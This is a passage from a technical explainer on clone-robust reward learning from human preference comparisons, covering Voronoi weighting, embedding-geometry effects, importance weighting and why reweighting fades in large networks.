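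This reply fails if the favoured copy has few labels. Suppose annotators compared (0,0) with (1,1) 200 times, but with the near-clone at (0.9, 1) only once. The standard error of a win rate from n comparisons is at most 0.5/√n, so it is about 0.035 for the original and 0.5 for the clone. Voronoi weights give the clone 94% of the group's weight, so the group's win rate depends mostly on the one new label instead of the 200 old ones, and its standard error is about 0.47.

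An equal split would reduce the error only to 0.25. Splitting the group's weight in proportion to the number of comparisons would bring it back to 0.035. A developer can do this, because clone robustness constrains only the group's total weight, but they would have to decide which responses form a group.

The uneven split also allows manipulation. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that an attacker could craft near-clones that take all the weight from the originals. In reward learning, an attacker who also supplied the labels for such a copy could largely determine the fitted reward for that answer.

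### Clone fairness conflicts with stable groups

Berriaud and Wattenhofer also consider an axiom called *class continuity*, which requires that when near-clones join a set, the total weight of each original and its clones stays close to the original's previous weight. This is essentially the group-weight condition. They reject it because, together with symmetry, it contradicts clone fairness.

Their proof uses one response at the origin and three others close together at distance 1 from it. Suppose two of the three, v and v′, are far closer to each other than to the third, u. By class continuity, v and v′ count as nearly one response, so the cluster behaves like a pair, u and v. That pair also counts as nearly one response, so it shares the total weight equally with the response at the origin. This gives u a weight of about 1/4, and v and v′ about 1/8 each. These weights persist however small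 the cluster becomes, so u and v can be arbitrarily close and still have very different weights, which violates clone fairness.

For reward learning, it makes more sense to give up clone fairness than class continuity, because the direct bound relies on class continuity. Voronoi weights satisfy class continuity for a fixed S. Local voting satisfies symmetry and clone fairness, so it cannot also satisfy class continuity.

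Clone fairness also gives little protection in large sets, because it limits the difference between two weights rather than their ratio. Among 2,000 responses, the average weight is 0.0005, so a tolerance of 0.001 would allow one of two near-clones to have almost no weight.

### What locality guarantees for rewards

The locality axiom still gives some protection. For a fixed M, as a clone approaches x, the weights of responses more than 2R from x converge to their old values, so any weight that the group of x gains must come from responses within 2R of x. This bound extends the direct argument and does not come from the published papers.

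The win rates of those responses differ from those of x by at most KR/2, where K limits how fast annotators' rewards change with distance. By the first-order conditions, their fitted rewards differ from that of x by at most KR/(2λ). Replacing one of them with x as an opponent therefore has a limited effect. If T is the sum of the absolute changes in their weights, then in the limit no old reward changes by more than

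T · KR · (1/2 + 1/(8λ)) / λ

For example, with K = 4.6, R = 0.05 and T = 0.1, the bound is 0.014 for λ = 1 and 0.40 for λ = 0.1. Unlike the bound for stable group weights, this bound does not shrink to zero as the clone approaches x. Locality therefore does not imply clone robustness as Procaccia and colleagues define it, but it keeps the change small when R is small.

But R cannot be small in high dimensions. Two balls in 1,500 dimensions share about 5% of their volume if their centres are a tenth of a radius apart. For the balls around two near-clones at distance 0.1 to share half their volume, R must be about 2.9. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so no response is further than 2R from x, and the locality axiom guarantees nothing.

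Local voting may still work well in that setting. At R = 2.9, responses at distance 0.76 (cosine similarity 0.71) share less than a millionth of their volume, so the leak between them is negligible, but the two near-clones still count as 1.5 responses. Raising R to 10 reduces that count to 1.15, but responses at distance 0.76 then share 14% of their volume, so the leak is no longer negligible.

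## How much depends on the embedding and the reference space?

All these schemes compute weights from distances between embeddings, and Voronoi weights also need a reference space S. The clone guarantee assumes the embedding and S are already chosen, so Halpern and colleagues describe it as relative to a fixed geometry. A developer no longer has to find the duplicates but does have to specify when two responses count as close, and that choice can determine which response ranks first.

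### Two changes that reverse the ranking

The a, b, c population shows this in two dimensions. (The example does not come from the published papers.) Place a at (0,0), b at (1,0) and c at (1,1), with the unit square as S. Response a then has the highest weighted average win rate. Now make one of two changes:

- Double the vertical axis of both the space and the points, so that S is two units high and c moves to (1,2).
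- Leave the points where they are and extend S upwards to a height of 2.

| Version | Weights of a, b, c | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 0.375, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.484 | a |
| Vertical axis doubled | 0.281, 0.25, 0.469 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.479 | b |
| S extended upwards | 0.1875, 0.125, 0.6875 | 0.483 | 0.570 | 0.492 | b |

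The responses and the annotators' choices are the same in all three versions. Response b wins whenever the weight of c exceeds 0.425, and much smaller changes than the ones made here would be enough for that. Stretching the vertical axis by 29% or extending S by 9% would do it.

The direct bound from the robustness proof applies here too, because it covers any change of weights. Doubling the axis changes the weights by a total of 0.19 in absolute value, and extending S changes them by 0.625. Adding the near-clone at (0.9,1) changed them by only 0.09. In this example, an arbitrary choice about geometry changes the weights more than the near-clone the method is designed to handle.

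All three versions are clone-robust. Adding an exact copy of c would not change any row of win rates, so robustness gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

### Different answers that lie close together

An embedding can place two answers close together even when annotators judge them very differently. Changing one word can reverse an instruction or make a statement false, but many embeddings mainly reflect how much of the wording has changed.

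Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested an 80-million-parameter embedding model on 8,327 held-out sets of three texts: an original passage, a near-copy with one fact altered, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. In 99.58% of sets, the model placed the altered copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for altered copies and 0.827 for faithful rewrites, which correspond to distances of about 0.13 and 0.59.

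Negation causes the same problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that a sentence and its negation have high cosine similarity, and proposes further training on sets of sentences that differ in negation or in how strongly they hedge. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most of the general-purpose embeddings it tried failed a simple negation example.

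The failure comes partly from how people write. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared reversed instructions with faithful restatements under nine embedding configurations. In natural writing, a reversal kept about 72% of the original words and a full restatement about 6%, and the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the pairs for word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best configurations then gave a restatement a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. These embeddings carry information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test was small, with ten pairs in each condition.

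Such an error causes two problems for reward learning. The first is that it requires a large K, the constant that limits how fast annotators' rewards can change with distance. If an annotator picks the correct version over the altered one 95% of the time, the rewards for the two versions differ by ln 19, or about 2.9. At a distance of 0.13, K is then at least 23. The clone theorem still holds, but it allows win rates to change by up to Kε/4, which is about 0.74 at that distance, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

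The other problem is that the two answers share one group's weight, which Voronoi weights can split very unevenly. Suppose c is at (1,1), its opposite, d, is at (0.9,1), and annotators treat d as they treat b. Then d gets a weight of 0.395 and c only 0.025, so c hardly counts as an opponent, and a leads b by 0.131 in weighted average win rate. If c and d swap places, the lead falls to 0.010. With free rewards, c's reward would still reflect its own win rates, because its weight cancels. In a shared network, c's comparisons would have about a sixteenth of the weight of d's, so the network would learn little from them.

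How often this happens depends on the prompts. Two answers to a factual or medical question may differ only in a number or the word "not", while a description of Paris that focuses on art and one that focuses on food differ in most of their words.

### Rewordings that lie far apart

The opposite error is to give one answer several cells. In the unit square, suppose someone rewords c and the embedding places the new version in the empty corner at (0,1). Each of the four responses then has a weight of 0.25, so c and its rewording together have 0.5, and b wins. The standard MLE does the same when a copy of c is added.

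The faithful rewrites in Adeola's test were a hard case because they were on average about five times as long as the originals. But even among the quarter that expanded least, the altered copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was, by 0.12 in average similarity. The gap was 0.22 among the quarter that expanded most. In a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles, versions with the same content had an average similarity of 0.79. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.71 between different ideas for the same request. The two studies used different embedding models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing a response's style can move it nearly as far as changing its idea.

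Coarse distinctions are much more reliable. On the same collection, the untrained model ranked a restyled version of a text above a text with different content 99.87% of the time. Responses to one prompt are harder to separate than unrelated texts because they share a subject.

Adeola also trained the model to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than altered copies. Average similarity rose to 0.982 for rewrites and fell to 0.950 for altered copies, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71% of cases. The training also reduced the share of correct results from 99% to 88% when the model searched a large pool for other versions of a text.

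Text length can distort embedding distances even when the content is the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. Average similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with the BGE encoder and from 0.90 to 0.97 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Under BGE, long responses would therefore appear more densely clustered than short ones, and a density-based weight would count them less.

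However, *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts with one encoder and found no correlation with length strong enough to change cosine similarity materially. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that effects attributed to length may come from how a model combines word vectors into one and from changes of subject within a text. To separate these causes, its experiments lengthen texts by repeating sentences, joining neighbouring ones and joining random ones. The effect varies between encoders, but developers can easily measure it.

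### Similarity depends on what is being compared

Some pairs have no single correct distance. Two restaurant reviews, for example, might agree about the food and disagree about the price. Researchers who study conditional similarity ask how alike two sentences are in a stated respect. In the dataset that *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) revises, each pair of sentences has two conditions, one under which the sentences are similar and one under which they are not.

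An embedding can take the condition into account. *CASE* (2025) encodes the condition together with the sentence, then subtracts the embedding of the condition alone. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains an encoder that reads both the question and the answer and groups answers that agree on the fact the question asks for. The encoder also groups identical wrong answers, which clone detection needs because repeated wrong answers are clones too.

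The clone theorem assumes that annotators' rewards change slowly with distance, which suggests that the embedding should separate answers that differ in whatever the annotators care about. Topic is a good choice for the Paris study, because the instructions to the simulated visitors mention only topics. If visitors cared whether the opening hours were right, an embedding that grouped by topic would place answers they valued very differently close together. No published test has fitted the weighted MLE with a conditional embedding.

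### Cosine distance, scaling and dimension reduction

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance often makes no difference. The squared distance from a point u to a response y is |u|² − 2u·y + |y|². The first term is the same for every response, so the nearest response is the one that maximizes

u·y − |y|²/2

If all embeddings have length one, the second term is also the same for all responses, so the nearest response is the one with the highest cosine similarity to u. When lengths vary, the two distances can give different nearest responses.

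Multiplying every coordinate of S and of the responses by the same number leaves the Voronoi weights unchanged. Multiplying some coordinates by more than others, as in the stretch example above, can change them. *Whitening*, a common step that rescales all the axes to give every direction the same variance, is generally an uneven stretch of this kind.

Subtracting the average embedding from every response preserves the distances between responses but moves the responses relative to a fixed S. Rescaling the centred vectors to length one changes those distances. When Liu and Shu applied both steps to data from an experiment on AI-assisted writing, a genuine effect reversed direction.

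Dropping dimensions can only bring responses closer together, and two answers that differ only in the dropped directions become exact clones. In Liu and Shu's data, the ten leading directions held 66% of the variance under DeBERTa but only 21% to 23% under the two sentence encoders, so keeping ten would discard most of the variance under the sentence encoders. Keeping every dimension does not guarantee a good embedding. The production system that Frias tested used shortened vectors and separated reversals from restatements no better than chance, and restoring the full length did not help.

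### A cube in 1,500 dimensions

In the square, a random point usually has one response clearly nearer than the others. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly all points are about equally far from every response, and small systematic differences determine which is nearest. The calculations here and in the discussion of outliers do not come from the published papers.

Procaccia and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 1,500 principal components, then drew points from the unit cube. Principal component analysis centres the responses on the origin, which is a corner of the cube if its coordinates run from 0 to 1, as the unit square's do in their two-dimensional example. A random point of the cube would then be about 22 units from the origin, while the responses are all within about one unit of it. The response nearest to the random point would typically be only about 0.2% closer to it than the average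 response.

To see which response wins, write u as the centre of the cube plus a random offset v. The quantity to maximize becomes

½ Σ yᵢ − |y|²/2 + v·y

where yᵢ are the coordinates of y. Only the last term changes from one random point to the next, and its standard deviation is |y|/√12, or about 0.29|y|. The first two terms give each response a fixed advantage or handicap. Principal components are uncorrelated across the responses, so the variance of the coordinate sum equals the average squared length. The first term therefore varies between responses with a standard deviation of about half their typical length, which is √3 times the random part.

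This fixed advantage depends on the cube's position and orientation, not on how crowded a response's neighbourhood is. It even depends on the sign of each principal component, which is a software convention. Flipping a sign leaves every distance between responses unchanged but changes the coordinate sums, and so the weights.

The effect on the weights could be large. If 2,000 responses had centred embeddings of equal length, nearly at right angles to one another, with normally distributed coordinate sums, no response would be much more crowded than any other, so the ideal weights would be nearly equal. But the ten best-placed responses would get about 70% of the cube. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², would be about 10. This is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same variance. Roughly nine in ten responses would receive none of 100,000 random points. Because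 the loss multiplies two weights, a few comparisons would dominate the fit.

Real responses cluster by topic and differ in length, so these figures are only a guide to the Paris study. Procaccia and colleagues do not report the distribution of their weights, which would show whether the same thing happened there.

Some of this dependence is easy to avoid. A ball centred on the average response is the same in every direction, so rotating the axes or flipping a sign has no effect. The developer still has to choose the ball's radius.

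### The two choices of S in the Paris study

Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the unit cube may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. Their second reference space keeps every coordinate within a factor of two of an observed value, so it should contain fewer such points. Romance also ranked first with this space.

The definition of the second S allows two readings. If all the coordinates must match the same response, S is a collection of boxes, one around each response, with sides proportional to the size of its coordinates. In 1,500 dimensions, a response whose coordinates are all 1% larger than another's has a box with about three million times the volume (1.01^1,500), so almost all the weight could go to one response. If each coordinate may match a different response, S is close to a single large box reaching to about twice the most extreme values in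 each direction. This version is much better behaved because it surrounds the data, and flipping the sign of a component flips the box with it.

Under either reading, S depends on where the origin is, because "within a factor of two" is a wide range for a large coordinate and a very narrow one for a coordinate near zero, so adding a constant to every embedding would change S relative to the responses. S also depends on the responses themselves, so adding a clone can change it, which the theorem does not allow.

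The agreement between the two choices of S is still some evidence that the topic ranking does not depend on one particular S. But testing two choices with one embedding model and one prompt is not enough to answer Berriaud and Wattenhofer's objection that the reference space is arbitrary.

### Outliers and nonsense

A response that resembles nothing else has no neighbours to share its region with. It may be a rare but serious answer, which the method is meant to protect, or it may be a garbled string or a reply to another question. The weights cannot distinguish serious answers from irrelevant ones. In the extended square, c gets 69% of the weight only because it is the response nearest to an empty region.

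Pure nonsense does less harm than its weight suggests, because the order of the sensible responses stays the same if they all beat the nonsense almost every time. When each response has its own reward parameter, a nonsense response of weight w mainly strengthens the penalty on reward gaps between the others, as if λ had become λ/(1 − w). In a shared network, nonsense also wastes training effort. If it has half the weight, comparisons between sensible responses have only a quarter of the total weight.

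The harm is greater when annotators disagree about an outlier or when it has only a few labels, because every other response's weighted average win rate then depends heavily on a contested or poorly measured comparison with that outlier.

One reply is to make S smaller. The expression u·y − |y|²/2 shows what this does. In a large S, the first term dominates and favours long centred vectors, which are the outliers. In a small S, the second term dominates and favours short ones, which are the most typical responses. Suppose 2,000 responses in 1,500 dimensions have centred embeddings of length 0.55, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.7, and one outlier has length 1. If all are nearly at right angles to one another, the outlier's weight is:

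| Reference space, centred on the average response | Weight of the outlier, relative to an equal share |
|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | Practically 0 |
| Cube with sides of length 1 | About 2 |
| Cube with sides of length 2 | About 14 |

Shrinking S therefore replaces one bias with another, and no size is neutral in general. A developer who wants to keep rare answers but exclude nonsense cannot do so by changing only the size of S.

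Local voting, Berriaud and Wattenhofer's scheme, limits the problem differently, by capping an isolated response at the votes within its own radius R. A nonsense response then counts only as much as any other isolated response. The developer has to choose R instead of S, and faces the difficulties in high dimensions described earlier.

A third reply is to fill S with real text. A developer could have a language model write, say, 1,000 reference responses to the prompt, embed them, and weight each candidate by the share of references closest to it. These references would lie where actual responses do, unlike random points in a cube, which correspond to no text, so few of them would be closest to a nonsense candidate. If the reference set stays fixed, adding an exact copy to M still leaves the group weights unchanged. For a group with 30% of the weight, the standard error from 1,000 references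 is only about 1.4 percentage points.

But references from the same model that wrote M would bring back that model's imbalance. If 85% of its metaphors for time use a river, river metaphors in M would get about 85% of the weight, much as in the standard MLE. The method would protect against copies that somebody adds to M, but not against repetition in the model's own output. References from several models, from people, or from prompts that ask for diverse answers would give different weights. Halpern and colleagues write the average win rate for a general distribution of opponents, which makes this choice explicit. Which distribution to aim for is a separate statistical question.

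### Checks before relying on the weights

A developer can test most of these problems without collecting new preference labels:

1. **Try the embedding on known cases.** For a sample of responses, write a faithful rewording and a version with one important fact or instruction reversed. Count how often the reversed version is closer. Frias shows why some of the pairs should match in word overlap: otherwise the test measures wording and can make a usable embedding look worthless.
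2. **Test for length.** Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of similar length and recomputed their measure. This placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between two political groups. The same substitution works for weights: if the replacements get weights similar to the originals', length explains much of the weighting.
3. **Look at how concentrated the weights are.** Report the effective sample size, the largest weights and the number of responses that received no random points. Reading the ten responses with the largest weights will usually reveal nonsense.
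4. **Turn the axes.** Apply a random rotation to the centred embeddings, keep S where it is and recompute the weights. Distances between responses do not change, so any change in group weights beyond sampling error comes from the shape and position of S.
5. **Vary the geometry.** Repeat the fit with a second embedding model and with a larger and a smaller S. For each change, add up the absolute changes in weight, and check whether the top responses keep their order.
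6. **Find the tipping point.** For two leading responses, calculate how much weight must move before they swap places, as with the 0.425 for c. If the changes in the previous check exceed that amount, the data do not settle the order of the two.

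## Is this importance weighting?

Algebraically, the weighted MLE is importance weighting, a standard correction for data that come from one distribution when the goal is an average under another. It applies the correction to both responses in a comparison, with the uniform distribution on S as the target. Unlike in the usual practice, the developer chooses the target distribution instead of observing it, and the aim is rewards that stay the same when the set of candidates grows, rather than accuracy on a known population.

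### Density ratios for pairs

Suppose responses come from a distribution q, but the developer wants the average loss under a target distribution t. Multiplying each loss by t/q corrects the difference, because a response that is twice as common in the data as in the target then counts half as much:

E_q[ (t(x)/q(x)) · loss(x) ] = E_t[ loss(x) ]

The ratio t/q is the *density ratio* or importance weight. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied it to *covariate shift*, where inputs follow different distributions in training and in use but the relation between input and output stays the same. In reward learning the input is a pair of responses and the output is the annotator's choice. The relation between them stays the same as long as the choice doesn't depend on how the developer selected the pair.

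If the developer draws the two responses independently, the weight of the pair is the product t(x)t(y) / (q(x)q(y)). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) derive this product for reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability that annotators prefer x to y cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the full ratio.

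For example, suppose 80% of responses give answer A and 20% give answer B, and the target has 50% of each. The single weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B.

| Pair | Share of random pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 64% | 0.39 | 25% |
| A with B | 32% | 1.56 | 50% |
| B with B | 4% | 6.25 | 25% |

The last column gives the result expected from random pairs drawn from the target. No weight can produce that result if the data contain no B.

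### Voronoi cells as density estimates

Nobody knows q for a typical preference dataset, but Voronoi cells provide an estimate. If m candidates come from q, each cell contains about 1/m of q's probability on average. Within a small cell q is nearly constant, so the cell's volume is about 1/(m q(x)). The uniform target has density 1/|S|, and therefore

w(x) = volume of cell / |S| ≈ t(x) / (m q(x))

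The factor 1/m only turns a sum over candidates into an average. In the weighted MLE, w(x)w(y) is then an estimated importance weight for the pair (x, y), and in the penalty, w(x) is an estimated importance weight for the response x.

Loog (2021) proposes the same estimate for ordinary classification in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting*, first presented in 2012. He weights each training point by the number of target samples in its Voronoi cell. Procaccia and colleagues scatter random points over S and count how many fall nearest to each response. This is Loog's procedure with artificial points as the target sample.

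Loog tested the method on fourteen small classification datasets, making the training data unrepresentative by removing about four-fifths of the points in part of each dataset. With a quadratic classifier, a version that adds one to every count had the lowest error in 16 of 28 comparisons with the plain count and three other ways of estimating density ratios. The data had at most 121 dimensions, and usually far fewer. In a 1,500-dimensional cube, where a response's weight may depend mostly on the cube's position, the approximation above can fail completely.

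Even in low dimensions, one neighbour gives a noisy estimate. For candidates spread at random along a line, the length of a cell has a standard deviation of about 71% of its mean, and this ratio doesn't shrink as m grows. Averages over many responses can still converge because the errors cancel. *On L₂-consistency of nearest neighbor matching* (2019) studies this convergence for weights based on a single neighbour.

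### A target that no data can check

If the target t is observed, a developer can draw new data from it and check whether the weighted fit predicts them better. This is impossible for the uniform distribution on S, because most points in S don't correspond to any text. Choosing t therefore means deciding which opponents should count.

Clone robustness doesn't help with that decision. Adding copies to M changes q but not t, so for any fixed t, even an odd one, correcting for q gives the same answer as before.

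The decision would matter less if one set of rewards could explain all the choices. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) credits Shimodaira with showing that importance weights can have no effect when the model is correctly specified, and that ordinary maximum likelihood is then asymptotically best. Copies are harmless under the same condition, as the case of a single Bradley–Terry annotator showed. When the model is misspecified, the weights in both problems determine how the fit distributes its errors.

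Here, unlike in many applications, a more flexible model wouldn't remove most of the misfit, because even a model with a free reward for every response can't fit the preferences of annotators who disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example based on a survey that asked people how seriously they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. In that example, changing how often each answer enters the comparisons changes which answer ranks first.

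### Uniform, model or human responses

The main alternative to a uniform target is the distribution of responses that some model or group of people produces. Halpern and colleagues discuss using the base model, which is the language model before preference training. A response's score is then its chance of beating one of the base model's answers.

This target keeps information that the uniform one discards. An answer may be common because it suits most users, and the reward model must be accurate on the answers the language model will give. However, an answer also gets more weight just because the model repeats it. In the population with answers a, b and c, if the base model gives c half the time, b ranks above a, just as it did when a copy of c was added.

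| Target | What determines an answer's weight as an opponent | Does repetition by the base model count? |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard MLE) | Its share of M | Yes, if M comes from that model |
| Uniform on S | Its share of the embedding space | No |
| Base model's responses | How often the base model gives it | Yes |
| Current model's responses | How often the model gives it at this stage of training | Only as far as it persists |
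| Responses written by people | How often people give it | No, but repetition by people does |

A developer can also mix the base model's output distribution with the uniform distribution on S. If c accounts for half of the base model's output but a third of S, a would come first once the uniform distribution makes up more than about 45% of the mixture.

Ackermann and colleagues use the current model as the target. As training changes the language model, its responses drift away from those that annotators judged, and the reward model becomes unreliable on them. They therefore refit the reward model to the old comparisons, which requires no new labels, and weight each comparison by how much more likely the current model is than the original one to write both responses.

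These weights don't protect against clones added to the dataset. They use the original model's probabilities for q, which don't change when someone adds a hundred copies of one response, so each copy gets the full weight. Estimating q from M itself, as Voronoi cells do, makes the copies share that weight.

The experiments also show little about importance weights at full strength, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the density ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two rounds of refitting. But they also changed the penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6%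 to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

### The cost in variance

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier because it relies on fewer labels. If the labels are independent and equally noisy, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this cost. (The calculations here and in the discussion of clipping do not come from the published papers.)

Suppose M contains 99 near-copies of one answer and a lone response with a different answer, and each answer occupies half of S. The lone response has a weight of 0.5, and each near-copy has 0.5/99, so the 100 responses have an effective sample size of about 4. If annotators compare some other response once with each of the 100, the standard error of its weighted average win rate can be as high as 0.25, against 0.05 with equal weights. Adding more near-copies barely helps, since the effective sample size can't exceed 4 while the lone response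 has one label. Using half of the 100 labels on the lone response would bring the standard error back to 0.05.

The effective sample size shrinks more when each response appears in only one comparison, because the loss then multiplies two uneven weights. If the developer splits these 100 responses into 50 random pairs, the pair with the lone response has two thirds of the total weight, and the effective number of pairs is 2.2.

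Voronoi weights reduce the effective sample size even when there is nothing to correct. Suppose the candidates come uniformly from an interval, so that the true density ratio is the same for all of them. A cell's length is half the sum of the gaps on either side, and for large m these gaps behave like independent exponential variables. The variance of the length is therefore half the squared mean, and the effective sample size is m/(1 + ½), or two thirds of m. With each response in one random pair, the effective number of pairs is four ninths of the actual number. For points scattered at random in a plane, the effective number of responses falls by less, about 22%.

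However, Voronoi weights reduce another source of error. With equal weights, the average depends on which candidates happened to be sampled, while Voronoi weights correct for gaps and clumps, much like a rule for numerical integration. On an interval, with accurately known win rates that vary smoothly, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/m² instead of 1/√m. The advantage fades as the dimension grows, because the nearest response is then rarely close. It also matters less in a dataset with one label per response, where most of the error comes from label noise.

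### Clipping and smoothing

Practitioners often accept some bias to reduce the variance. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, so limiting large weights is the obvious step. There are several ways to do it:

- *Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap.
- *Flattening*, also from Shimodaira, raises each density ratio to a power between 0 and 1.
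- *Relative weights* divide t by a mixture of q and t instead of by q. If the mixture is 90% q, no ratio can exceed 10.
- *Add-one smoothing*, as in Loog's best version, adds one to the count in each cell.

All four weaken the clone guarantee because they act on each response separately. Copying a heavily weighted response splits its weight among the copies, and the limits no longer restrict these smaller weights. The next table applies all four to the example above, before and after adding four exact copies of the lone response. Under a robust scheme, that response's answer would have the same share in both cases.

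| Scheme | Effective sample size before copying | Share of the lone answer | Share after four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi weights | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clipped at 0.1 | 29 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Flattened, power ½ | 60 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Relative, 90% q | 37 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Add-one, 1,000 random points | 5 | 0.455 | 0.457 |
| Equal weights | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Target half uniform, half base model | 14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

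With a fixed cap, the answer's share can't rise above the 0.50 it would have had without clipping. Flattening, which raises each weight to the power η, sets no such limit. A group of k exact copies counts k^(1−η) times as much as one response, so a hundred copies count ten times as much at η = ½. Add-one smoothing is nearly harmless when random points far outnumber responses. But with 1,000 reference texts and 2,000 responses, two thirds of the total weight would come from the added 1s, and copying would work almost as well as under the standard MLE.

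The last row changes the target instead of the weights, assuming that the base model gives the lone answer 1% of the time and that the target stays fixed when copies are added. The effective sample size rises from 4 to 14 and the guarantee still holds, although the lone answer now counts for about half as much as under the uniform target. A developer could also cap the combined weight of each group, but would then have to define the groups.

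### Networks that fit every choice

A further difficulty is that the theory assumes annotators disagree about the same pairs, so no rewards can reproduce every choice and the weights determine the compromise. But in most real datasets each response appears only once, so no two choices conflict directly, and a large network can be trained to give every chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one.

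Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights lose their effect in this situation. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly influenced predictions early on, but after enough passes through the data (*epochs*), networks with very different weights made similar predictions. Removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect.

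This is because the logistic loss is close to e^(−z) when the chosen response leads by a large reward gap z. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives e^(−(z − ln w)), which is the same as reducing the gap by ln w. Even a weight of 256 reduces the gap by only 5.5. If training keeps widening the gaps, a fixed reduction eventually makes no difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

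Wang and colleagues point out that giving a data point a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it. In the limit, training a linear classifier leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which repeated points don't move. The weights therefore lose their influence, and so do exact repetitions of a comparison. Near-clones with new wordings or new opponents are different data points, so they can still change the result.

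Other losses don't necessarily help. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that with squared loss, weighted and unweighted training of very wide networks converge to almost the same model, even if the weights change during training. Wang and colleagues restore the effect of weighting with a loss that falls off polynomially instead of exponentially, and report up to 9% higher test accuracy than with weighted cross-entropy. In reward learning, however, the ranking by weighted average win rate relies on the slopes of the logistic loss at z and −z always adding up to −1, and a polynomial tail breaks this property.

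Regularization can also preserve the weights' influence. A penalty on large parameters stops the gaps from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on a penalty makes the strength of the correction depend on an unrelated setting. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be large enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In the weighted MLE, λ controls this penalty, so a developer who sets it close to zero in a large network may also lose the effect of the weighting.

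The other option is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, too, weighting evens out the speed of learning but leaves the end point unchanged. By analogy, similarity weights would help a reward model learn distinctions among rare answers before training ends.

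Current practice mostly stays within this early phase. *RewardBench 2* (2025) says that reward models are commonly trained for one epoch, though some recent work got good results from two or more. Byrd and Lipton experimented with a language model that is normally trained for three or four epochs, and the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect. The Paris study made about 256 passes through 1,000 comparisons, so its weights were at greater risk of fading. Its weighted and unweighted fits still ranked the topics differently, so the weights had not faded completely.

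If the developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer, there may be too few parameters to fit every choice. Weights then still affect the result, but weighting by the density ratio alone can be too weak. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculate the best weight for a two-class problem with squared loss. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, the best weight for the rare class is 7, although the ratio of the class sizes is 4. No one has derived the corresponding correction for pairs of responses, which would also have to act on whole groups to keep the clone guarantee.

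### Weights learned from a target set

Developers who can collect examples of their target don't need to estimate densities. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each training comparison from its effect on a reward model's loss on a small, trusted target set. They train the model, compute how that loss would change if each comparison counted slightly more or less, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat.

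The training data were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. One target set had 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and coding, and the test set had another 6,796. A separate set of 100 examples determined when to stop training. For a model with half a billion parameters, learned weights reduced the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little that carried over to this domain. In a comparison with methods that keep only the most useful training examples, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, and the best of those methods reached 0.619.

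For every budget of science comparisons that Driss and colleagues tried, using a small target set of 250 to learn weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

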